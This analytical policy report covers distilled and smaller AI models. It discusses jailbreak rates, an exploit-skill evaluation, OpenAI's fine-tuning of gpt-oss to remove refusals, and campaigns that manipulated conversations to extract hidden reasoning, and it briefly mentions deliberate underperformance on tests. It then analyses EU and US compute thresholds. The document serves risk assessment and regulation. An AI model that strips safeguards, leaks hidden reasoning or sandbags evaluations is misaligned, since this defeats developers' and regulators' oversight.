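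| Model | Prompts that get through | Combined with ExploitGym | Combined with recent flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 20.2% | 4.5% | 1.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 12.5% | 1.5% | 0% |

On recent flaws, Sol is less than half as useful to an attacker as Astra. On ExploitGym, Sol is slightly more useful because its weaker refusals outweigh its lower skill. These estimates are crude because they multiply results from tests with different prompts, treat refusal and skill as independent, and leave out the filters that OpenAI runs in practice. Including the filters would widen the difference on ExploitGym, though, because Astra's are stronger.

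The case for giving GPT-6 Sol lighter cyber safeguards depends on which attacks a developer is considering. Sol's lack of skill is a strong protection against attacks that require finding new flaws in well-defended software, but a much weaker one against attacks that use older, unpatched flaws. The case is stronger for Luna, which is both less capable than Sol and more resistant to cyber jailbreaks.

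A smaller model's low price can be a reason against lighter safeguards as well as for them. GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much per token as GPT-6.2 Astra and succeeds almost as often on recent flaws. If the two use similar numbers of tokens, an attacker with a fixed budget gets nearly four times as many successful attempts from Sol. GPT-6 Sol's low skill on recent flaws more than cancelled out its price advantage, but that is no longer true of GPT-6.2 Sol. A developer that set safeguards by price or size would therefore put the stronger ones on the wrong model.

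In biology, the argument that a weaker model needs fewer safeguards was already poor in September. GPT-6 Sol scored about the same as Astra on two of the four Critical-level tests, yet failed about ten times as often on severe biology jailbreaks. It therefore needs at least as much external protection as Astra does. Luna failed more often still, crossed two of the High thresholds, and may lack the activation classifiers that Sol has. A developer could reasonably give Luna lighter safeguards for cybersecurity and heavier ones for biology, but could not reach that decision from a single judgement of the model's overall capability.

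## What happens when the developer no longer controls the smaller model?

Filters, monitoring and access tiers protect a model only while its developer runs it. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the filters and retrain it. An outsider can also train a smaller model on the outputs of a company's model, and the company never controls the smaller one. In both cases, the only protections left are the limits on what the model can do and whatever refusals it still has.

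*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, notes that developers can't recall weights after publishing them, and that users can get past built-in safeguards with fine-tuning or jailbreaks. It also finds that safety practices differ significantly between developers and that there are no commonly adopted standards.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger model. Their paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), criticises earlier open releases, including Google's first Gemma models and Meta's Llama 3, for estimating harm from how often the released model refused harmful requests, since a determined attacker would retrain the model first.

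The researchers therefore retrained gpt-oss themselves. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. One version almost never refused unsafe requests and kept its general ability. They also tried to make the model as skilled as they could in biology and cyberattacks.

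Testing only the released model would have missed much of what it could do after retraining. On long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After retraining, it scored above the roughly 20% that OpenAI estimated for human experts. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

OpenAI compared the retrained model with o3, a commercial model it had rated below High in both areas, using a helpful-only version of o3 for biology. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. On four tests from SecureBio, the two were about equal on average. Since o3 was below High, OpenAI could argue that gpt-oss was too. Google had reasoned similarly from its Pro model to Flash, but OpenAI's inference is safer because OpenAI first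 tried to make the weaker model as dangerous as possible. The near tie on SecureBio's tests still leaves little margin if an attacker retrains the model more effectively than OpenAI's researchers did.

OpenAI also asked how much the release would add to what people could already download. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. The retrained version was generally the strongest open model, about 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's R1 on SecureBio's tests. But the researchers had not retrained the competing models, so the comparison probably exaggerates the retrained version's lead.

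Retraining improved cyberattack skills much less. The model's score on professional-level hacking exercises rose slightly, but the increase could have been due to chance. On simulated networks, every model, including o3, failed completely unless the researchers gave it hints. The released gpt-oss had never refused in these cyber tests, so removing refusals couldn't help. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

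As a small distillation experiment within the cyber tests, the researchers trained gpt-oss on successful solutions written by an internal predecessor of o3, but gpt-oss's performance did not improve. OpenAI's later transfer study found gains from a teacher's exact reasoning, so the 2025 result doesn't show that distillation fails in cybersecurity. There were few exercises, and gpt-oss already had extensive training on similar work.

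Repeated attempts could make up for some of the missing skill. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching a downloaded copy of a program for flaws could make that many attempts. On a live system, hundreds of failed attempts would probably alert the defenders.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the test results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, even after hostile fine-tuning with OpenAI's own training methods.

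The test's limits all make it likely to underestimate the danger. The training sets were small and contained no unknown flaws in real software, and the model had only simple tools. OpenAI had also filtered harmful material, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the training data and cut several biology data sets by about half. The cut seems to have had little effect, because gpt-oss did about as well in biology as one would expect from o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without the cut. But Wallace and colleagues accept that the model could still become more capable if an attacker put the filtered documents back.

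Wallace and colleagues also warn against judging each release only by what it adds. If every new open model may exceed the best existing one by 3 points, ten releases can put the best open model 30 points higher without any single release looking important. They expected even small open models might reach High if progress continued. Thirteen months later, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Luna High in both biology and cybersecurity. Luna's weights are not public, but an open model of similar ability could not pass the test that gpt-oss passed.

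### How the safety gap grows with model size

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measure how much danger a model's safeguards hold back. They first estimate its effective dangerous capability:

E = a × c

where a is its accuracy on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of potentially dangerous knowledge, and c is the rate at which it complies with dangerous requests. The safety gap is the difference between E without the safeguards and E with them.

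The researchers tested Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. In both families, the gap widened as the models got larger. The formula suggests why. In a hypothetical example, both models comply with 20% of dangerous requests when their safeguards are intact and 90% when they are not.

| Model | Accuracy | E with safeguards | E without safeguards | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
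| Smaller | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Larger | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

Both models refuse equally well, and their refusals are equally easy to break. But the larger model contains twice as much knowledge, so losing its refusals does twice the damage.

E is a crude measure. WMDP questions have four possible answers, so a model that knows nothing but answers every question gets E = 0.25 by guessing. Choosing the right answer from a list is also much easier than guiding someone through laboratory work. The trend in E within a model family is therefore more informative than any single value.

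The evidence suggests that a smaller model is safer to publish than its larger sibling, at least within one generation. It doesn't support a fixed size limit, because small models are becoming more knowledgeable. Meta's Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters, scores 86.5% on the biology part of WMDP, and the larger Kimi K3 scores 89.1%. By this measure, the small model would expose almost as much knowledge as the large one if both lost their refusals.

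Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. Dombrowski and colleagues describe a well-meaning user who adapts an open model with harmless training data, which makes it less likely to refuse harmful requests, and then publishes the result or offers it as a service. Malicious users need no technical skill to misuse such a model, or one whose refusals someone removed on purpose before sharing it. Wallace and colleagues report that people have published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

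### What Meta reports for Muse Glimmer

Muse Glimmer is one of the clearest cases of an open model distilled from a closed one. Meta released it on August 10, 2026, and Meta's Hugging Face page for the model, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, says that Meta distilled it from Muse Spark. The compressed versions run on a single consumer graphics card, and the licence allows commercial use and modification.

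Meta's safety framework did not require a full assessment of Muse Glimmer, because its definition of "Frontier AI" excludes the model as generally less capable than Muse Spark. The weakness of such a definition is that a developer's exempt models can become more capable each time it releases a stronger flagship. Meta assessed Muse Glimmer anyway, "as a matter of prudence", and rated it at moderate risk or lower in chemistry and biology, cybersecurity, and loss of control.

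Only the chemistry and biology rating comes from tests of Muse Glimmer itself. Meta compared the model with two open models of similar size, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6, and with Kimi K3.

| Test | Muse Glimmer 30B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology (MBCT) | 41.5% | 50.6% | 45.9% | 58.9% |
| Human pathogens (HPCT) | 52.3% | 54.0% | 48.7% | 59.6% |
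| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 37.0% | 43.5% | 33.7% | 48.0% |
| WMDP, biology | 86.5% | 85.9% | 84.8% | 89.1% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 75.2% | 80.5% | 74.8% | 84.2% |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 80.2% | 75.8% | 69.1% | 81.9% |

Muse Glimmer performs about as well as other models of its size and worse than Kimi K3 on every test. Meta concludes that the release is unlikely to materially enable new threats. Its separate tests on the obstacles that usually stop real attackers gave the same rating.

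The table supports Meta's claim that Muse Glimmer adds little to what people can already download. The absolute scores are less reassuring, because all four open models are well above the 22.1% average that Anthropic gives for human experts on VCT, although the two companies may have used different versions of the test. Wallace and colleagues warned about this gradual rise in open models' capabilities.

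Meta inferred Muse Glimmer's cybersecurity and loss of control ratings from those of Muse Spark 1.0, a broadly stronger model that had received the same ratings. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* covers that model's assessment. The inference is reasonable for Muse Glimmer as released if Muse Spark's ratings describe the model without its external safeguards. Ratings that relied on filters wouldn't apply to a model that people can run without them. Meta didn't infer the chemistry and biology rating this way, perhaps because Muse Spark's rating in that area was higher.

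Publishing the weights weakens the inference further, because outsiders can add cyber training to Muse Glimmer but not to Muse Spark. Meta's model card mentions no test of Muse Glimmer after hostile fine-tuning. OpenAI's attempt with gpt-oss suggests that such training might achieve little, but gpt-oss failed mainly because it was bad at long tasks, which Meta built Muse Glimmer to do well. Muse Glimmer scores 51.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, compared with 36.9% for Gemma 4, so a direct cyber test would have been worthwhile.

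Meta recommends running Muse Glimmer with additional guardrails, and it tested common uses on systems with filters. Anyone who downloads the model can leave out these guardrails and filters. The model also has its own safety training, but an attacker could undo that training.

The figures for Gemma 4 come from Meta, a competitor of Google. Gemma 4 scores higher than Muse Glimmer on four of the six tests, so assessing its biology risk matters at least as much as assessing Muse Glimmer's. Google distilled the smaller Gemma 2 models from a larger teacher model, but Meta's figures can't show whether it distilled Gemma 4 from a closed Gemini model. They also can't show how capable Gemma 4 would be after hostile fine-tuning.

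Meta may soon publish a stronger model than Muse Glimmer. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* reports that Muse Spark 1.2 will also have open weights. A rating of Muse Glimmer that relies on it being weaker than the closed model would then matter much less than Muse Spark's own rating.

### Distillation without permission

An outsider who distils a model without permission chooses the training data and the safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that such copies are "unlikely to retain" the original's safeguards, and the Frontier Model Forum's brief gives a similar warning. OpenAI gives the example of someone who distils a model's cyber skills and uses the copy for attacks the original would have refused to support.

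The claim is certainly right about system-level safeguards, and the experiments on open models make it plausible for trained refusals. How much dangerous skill an outsider gets is less certain. OpenAI's controlled transfer study shows that a teacher model's hidden reasoning can add to a student's cyber skill, but a direct test would compare a known copy with its original on both skill and refusals.

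Anthropic also warns that dangerous capabilities can spread "with many protections stripped out entirely". Unauthorised distillation removes the original developer's control, but the new developer can still add refusals and filters. DeepSeek, for instance, gave R1 its own safety training, though the model proved easy to jailbreak.

Anthropic says three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026), MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The companies mostly sought skill in programming, tool use and long tasks, so filters for questions about weapons or cyberattacks would have blocked few of their requests.

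OpenAI reported a smaller campaign aimed at its models' hidden reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users, with most of the activity on two days in July 2026. OpenAI said people associated with Moonshot were at the core of the campaign, but it wasn't sure whether all the operators were one actor. It also said the requests were not necessarily successful. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that the operators manipulated exchanges with the models to make the reasoning reappear, without breaking its encryption or getting into a database.

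Tom's Hardware describes tests by independent researchers in which a weaker model revealed the hidden reasoning of a stronger model from the same company. The researchers found this problem at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and could no longer reproduce it after the companies acknowledged their report. A developer that wants to protect its flagship model's reasoning therefore has to check how each of its cheaper models handles that reasoning.

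### How well the defences work

Companies defend themselves by looking for accounts that act together or send unusual patterns of requests, training models not to reveal their reasoning, and scanning outputs for leaks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns* reports that Anthropic has tightened checks on education, research and start-up accounts. O'Shei explains that OpenAI's system discards hidden reasoning if someone edits an earlier part of the conversation. OpenAI now acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to Asianet Newsable.

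OpenAI measured its progress by having automated attackers try to recover reasoning that a model had produced for an earlier prompt. The attackers succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. For reasoning about the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. OKDIARIO reports that OpenAI used six attacker models and is also adding some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra.

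If the first pair of rates applied to the 16,000 requests in the July campaign, successes would fall from 8,640 to 32. That would make collecting a large training set much harder. But OpenAI ran the attacks itself, and people who want the data will look for methods that its attackers didn't try. The model and the safeguards both changed between the two tests, so the figures don't show how much each contributed.

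Anthropic says in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that early evidence suggests new methods have reduced the amount of data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. That would cut 16 million exchanges to between 160,000 and 1.6 million. DeepSeek trained its own R1 students on about 800,000 samples, so a 90% reduction could still leave enough for a useful student, while a 99% reduction might not. Anthropic also can't count data taken by accounts it hasn't detected.

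The purpose of hiding a model's reasoning is to limit what a student learns. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that some defences that seem to work straight after distillation fail once the student is trained further with reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's own study, the student without exact traces also outperformed the student with them at smaller computing budgets after such training. The fall from 54.0% to 0.2% is good evidence that OpenAI now hides reasoning better, but much weaker evidence that outsiders learn less from its models.

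Hiding a model's reasoning has a drawback for customers too. O'Shei argues that people who pay for the reasoning need to see it, because it often contains the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. Someone who can read an agent's intermediate steps may be able to stop it before it does damage. A summary helps, but it may leave out the step that would have revealed the problem.

### Commercial interests and the case for openness

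The companies that warn about adversarial distillation also lose money from it. A competitor that trains on Claude or GPT outputs can offer similar capabilities without paying the full cost of developing them. Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* reports that US technology shares plummeted after DeepSeek showed what it could do at a fraction of the usual cost. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman then accused DeepSeek of "inappropriately" distilling OpenAI's models.

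Political interests are also involved. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that Anthropic has consistently supported export restrictions to slow China's progress in AI. The US think tank CNAS (2026) calls adversarial distillation a strategic vulnerability because it bypasses the security that companies have built to protect their weights. That concern would remain even if every copied model refused all dangerous requests.

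These interests are a reason to check the claims, but outsiders can check only some of them. Independent researchers confirmed that attackers could recover hidden reasoning, but the attribution to particular companies relies mostly on account records and network data that the accusers hold. In July, Moonshot denied that it had made Kimi K3 by distillation. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, called it "too early" to judge if his company's models had served as teachers. Evidence that someone collected outputs doesn't show which model they trained on them, or how much the outputs improved it.

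Even the accusers accept that distillation is legitimate in itself. Anthropic calls it a "widely used and legitimate training method", and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that each technique in its brief has harmless uses. A researcher may ask a model to explain its reasoning or grade another model's answers, and a start-up may generate training data for a narrow task. Strict detection will catch some of these users, and the extra checks on research and start-up accounts fall on the people most likely to use these techniques harmlessly.

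Supporters of open models point to benefits that a company's own service can't easily match. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommends running the model locally for privacy and lower costs, for uses such as document analysis and personal assistants. Hugging Face distributes open models, so it also has an interest in their use. Open weights help safety research too. Dombrowski and colleagues could measure the safety gap only because Meta and Alibaba had published their weights, and Budathoki and colleagues needed weights to see how distillation changed refusals.

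The strongest objection to the companies' argument is that whether a model was distilled with permission doesn't determine how dangerous it is. A developer needs nobody's permission to distil its own model and publish the weights, but anyone can then remove the student model's refusals. A company that distils a rival's model without permission might keep the result on its own servers, behind good filters. If the concern is dangerous capabilities without safeguards, the authorised release could be worse.

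Permission still has some practical value. Meta knew what Muse Glimmer's teacher could do and could test the student before releasing it. A company that distils a model without permission may know much less about the teacher, and the teacher's developer may not learn that the student exists until it is on sale. But testing the student is possible in either case. The British and American government institutes measured Kimi K3's ability to write exploits without needing to know what Moonshot had trained it on.

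## What do laws and codes require of models derived from stronger ones?

The strictest duties in the main AI laws of the European Union, New York and California mostly apply to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, counted in arithmetic operations. A distilled model can fall below the threshold even when its teacher is far above it. Governments can test a finished model, though, without knowing how its developer trained it.

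Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, then trains a student on the teacher's outputs with 5 × 10²⁴. The teacher exceeds both the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations and the 10²⁶ threshold used by New York and California, but the student's own training falls below both. Whether a law covers the student therefore depends on what other computation the developer has to count.

### How the EU counts training compute

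Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total. The provider then has to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which models and companies the Act's duties cover.

According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, providers must count all computing that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. This includes pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, so the computing that the teacher uses to write the student's training text counts towards the student's total.

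A common approximation is that training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, while generating text takes about 2. Let r be the teacher's size divided by the student's, and f the share of the student's training tokens that the teacher wrote. If the student sees each token once, the total is

C = 5 × 10²⁴ × (1 + fr/3)

The table gives the result for a teacher ten times the student's size.

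| Share of training text written by the teacher | Total operations |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 30% | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 100% | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |

The student model crosses the EU threshold if the teacher model generated more than about 30% of the student's training text. A student trained mostly on ordinary text, and then on a small set of the teacher's best answers, stays well below the threshold, even though it could learn most of its dangerous skill from those answers.

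If the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for existing text, the teacher has to process every token, which takes a similar amount of compute. The developer probably has to count this compute because it contributes directly to the student's parameter updates, even though it may not be "synthetic data generation" in the usual sense.

The developer probably doesn't have to count the 3 × 10²⁶ operations that trained the teacher, because those operations updated the teacher's parameters and not the student's. The case for counting them is much stronger if the developer made the student by cutting down the teacher's network, since the student then starts with weights those operations produced.

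Providers may also estimate compute with any method that is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, such as tracking chip use or calculating from the model's architecture (Mayer Brown, 2025). A student model reported at 8 × 10²⁴ operations could therefore have taken 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

A student model below the threshold would still be a general-purpose model, so its provider would need a copyright policy and would have to publish a summary of the training content (European Commission, 2025). These duties do little to limit dangerous skills. However, Article 51 of the Act allows the Commission to classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the models above it.

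### When another company makes the smaller model

A company that trains a new student model on the outputs of another company's model is the provider of that student. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that someone who instead modifies the original model's weights becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Even then, the new provider has to document only the changes and the new training data.

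For a teacher trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the one-third threshold is 10²⁶ operations. A company that licensed the teacher's weights, shrank the network and retrained it with 5 × 10²⁴ operations would use a twentieth of that amount, so it would not become a provider.

The result can change if the company doesn't know how much compute the teacher's training took. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* also lists a fixed threshold for modifying models with systemic risk. It is a third of 10²⁵ (about 3.3 × 10²⁴), which the student's 5 × 10²⁴ exceeds. If this threshold applies when the teacher's compute is unknown, a company could face a stricter rule because it knows less about the teacher.

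*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), by lawyers at Technology's Legal Edge, says they have seen institutions quickly change an open model's capabilities with fairly small data sets and far less than a third of the original compute. OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss to answer dangerous biology questions is a similar case.

### The EU shortcut for "similarly safe or safer" models

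If the student's total training compute exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations, its developer can follow a voluntary code to show that it complies with the Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which covers systemic risk, includes a shortcut for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer already understands. That model could be the student's teacher.

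The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the full text, including the appendix with the conditions. The older model, called the safe reference model, must normally have passed a full risk assessment, and the EU's AI Office must have received the report. Neither is required for a model that was already on the market when the Code appeared in July 2025. In either case, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

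The developer must also know enough about the reference model, which the Code assumes is the case for a developer's own models. For another developer's model, it needs all the information required for a full assessment, including the weights. A company that had only collected the outputs of a rival's model therefore couldn't use that model as its reference.

The student has to meet three conditions for each risk, such as cyberattack or biological weapons:

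- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the student could cause harm.
- The student scores no higher than the reference model on light-weight tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
- No known difference in capabilities, behaviour or safeguards could be expected to increase the risk materially.

The developer must leave a safety margin for uncertainty in the tests and in what it knows about the reference model.

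If a student qualifies, its developer doesn't have to arrange independent evaluations before release, give outside researchers free access afterwards (including to a helpful-only version), or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the student qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates that the Code requires for a company's most capable models.

A company that uses the shortcut must still assess the student's risks itself, apply suitable safeguards and send the AI Office a report justifying the shortcut. The report must describe the student's training method and data and how the student differs from the company's other models. The AI Office could therefore learn which teacher a student was distilled from while the public did not.

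OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Sol show how much the third condition matters. In biology, a developer might treat Sol's very small lead over Astra on two tests as negligible, but its weaker resistance to jailbreaks and lighter outside safeguards would be harder to dismiss. In cybersecurity, a developer would have a stronger case because Sol scores much lower on most tests, although its refusals are weaker there too.

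GPT-6.2 Sol would more easily qualify for the shortcut on the test of recent software flaws, where it scored only slightly below the larger model in its family, even though it is far more dangerous than GPT-6 Sol. The shortcut compares a model with a reference that has already had a full assessment, so the smaller model can be very capable as long as the reference is at least as capable and the reference's risks are acceptable.

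The shortcut is less suitable for hidden traits. Light-weight capability tests wouldn't show that a student had learned to delete files too readily, and the third condition covers only differences the developer knows about. Independent evaluators might find such a trait, but under the shortcut the developer doesn't have to bring them in.

If the reference model loses its status, perhaps because an incident shows that its risks are unacceptable, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. The developer may have to act sooner, because a serious incident with a similar model, including the reference itself, can require an update to the student's report within a reasonable time. If the developer deliberately changes the student in a way that undermines the original safety case, it has to finish a new assessment before releasing the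 change.

The Code separately exempts a model from the requirement to secure models against theft if it is less capable than at least one model with open weights. A thief would gain little from stealing such a model, but the exemption covers more small models as open ones improve.

### New York's deleted distillation clause

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally covered some distilled models explicitly. According to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*, the version the governor signed in December 2025 defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or one made by distilling such a model at a compute cost above $5 million. Its definition of distillation also required the smaller model to have similar capabilities to the larger one.

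The price of computing determines whether this clause would have covered the student. If each operation costs the same for both models, the student costs a sixtieth as much as the teacher, so it exceeds the $5 million floor only if the teacher cost more than $300 million. With chips that perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rent for $2 an hour, the teacher would cost about $417 million and the student about $6.9 million. The clause would have applied at that price, but not if prices had been 30% lower.

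New York's original law would also have missed many developers that distilled another company's model. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the law covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. It would not have covered a start-up that had spent only $7 million, all of it on distilling a rival's model.

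*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor negotiated changes with lawmakers and signed the amended law on March 27, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but omits the cost test and the distillation clause.

New York's RAISE Act doesn't cover most distilled models, but it would cover one whose own training took more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that a developer makes to "a preceding foundation model". MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* goes too far in concluding that the law doesn't cover distilled models.

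Whether the law applies could therefore depend on the student's starting weights. A student that starts from random weights has used 5 × 10²⁴ operations, 5% of the threshold. Counting the operations needed to generate all its training text with a teacher ten times its size would bring the total only to 2.2 × 10²⁵. If the developer instead cuts down the teacher's own network and retrains it, the teacher appears to be a preceding foundation model. The total would then be 3.05 × 10²⁶, and the law would probably apply, even if the two students had identical skills.

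### California and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 1, 2026. Distillation alone doesn't bring a student model under the law, but starting from the teacher's weights might. The result should be the same in New York, because Cooley describes that state's new definition of a frontier model as nearly a word-for-word copy of California's. Illinois' SB 315 would also exclude a student trained from random weights if it counts compute the way California does.

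| Rule | Student trained from random weights | Student cut down from the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| EU systemic-risk duties | Covered if the teacher wrote over about 30% of the text (teacher ten times larger) | Probably covered if the teacher's developer makes it |
| New York, original law | Covered if computing cost over $5 million and the developer was large enough | Same, and possibly covered by the main compute test |
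| New York, amended law | Not covered | Probably covered |
| California SB 53 | Not covered | Probably covered |

Even where the American laws apply, they don't specify which dangerous skills a model may expose. Before releasing a frontier model in New York, a developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses and any restrictions. If the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, it must also summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks and publish a framework for managing them. According to Cooley, the amendment removed the original law's requirement for an annual outside audit and its ban on releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

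### Do compute thresholds miss distilled models?

Distillation makes training compute a worse measure of capability. In the Gemma experiment, the model trained with a teacher clearly outperformed the one trained from scratch, but the two would have practically the same total under an American-style count, which includes only the compute used to train each model itself. Counting the teacher's processing of the text as well would more than double the distilled model's total, by the approximation used above.

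The EU count therefore captures distillation better, but it still measures how much compute was used to run the teacher, not how useful the teacher's output was. Two teachers of the same size take about the same compute to run, even if one trained on ten times as much data and has far more dangerous knowledge. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the European Commission's research centre, discusses how hard it is to verify training runs, including undeclared ones. For a distilled model, regulators may also have to check how much data the teacher generated.

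Lowering the threshold would cover more students, but also many harmless models. To cover the student in the example while counting only that student's own training, New York would have to set its threshold twenty times lower, at 5 × 10²⁴. In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who led the drafting of the EU Code warn that hundreds of models may exceed even 10²⁵ within a few years. They had assumed the systemic-risk duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers.

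New York's law regulates the company that made the teacher, but this only partly covers risks from the student. The duties to assess and report risks concern frontier models, and the definition of catastrophic risk requires an incident in which a frontier model itself does something harmful. A large developer has to report on risks from internal use of a frontier model, which includes using the teacher to produce training data. But if the student later helps someone make a weapon, that help does not come from a frontier model as the law defines it.

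A company's own promises may cover more models than the law does. New York can fine a large developer that doesn't comply with its published framework up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. If a developer promises in its framework to test every smaller version of its models for biological and cyber risks, then releases a distilled model without testing it, the state could argue that the developer broke its framework. The developer could reply that the law requires a framework only for frontier models. Companies could also avoid this risk of fines by promising less in their frameworks.

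Duties on the teacher's developer don't cover a student model that an outsider trains. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use other developers' models, including through an API, are not frontier developers. A company that collected a teacher's answers through an API and used 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train a student on them still wouldn't be one. The EU rules would treat the company as the provider of its own model, but the company might have trouble estimating the compute that the teacher used to generate the answers.

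Capability tests are a better answer, because they measure the danger directly and work whether or not anyone admits to distillation. The EU Code's drafters suggest exploring thresholds based on capabilities. Such thresholds would need a quick screening test, since regulators can't give every small model a full assessment. A low score might reflect refusals, poor testing or deliberate underperformance rather than a lack of capability. The government would also have to decide which models to screen.

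The Code's drafters say the core of the Act's definition of systemic risk is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A small model that is always less capable than the leading models might never meet that test, even after it became more dangerous than the leading models of a year earlier. Meta's definition of "Frontier AI", which excluded Muse Glimmer, has the same weakness. A threshold set at a fixed level of dangerous capability would avoid this problem.

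New York's deleted clause could have helped identify models to screen. A law could require a short test of any substantial model distilled from one above the compute threshold, and impose heavier duties only if the distilled model showed dangerous skills. The law would also have to require developers to disclose distillation, because regulators can rarely tell from a model's behaviour whether it was distilled. From January 2028, the New York office that administers the RAISE Act must publish an annual report with any changes it recommends to the law, and could use it to propose such a rule.
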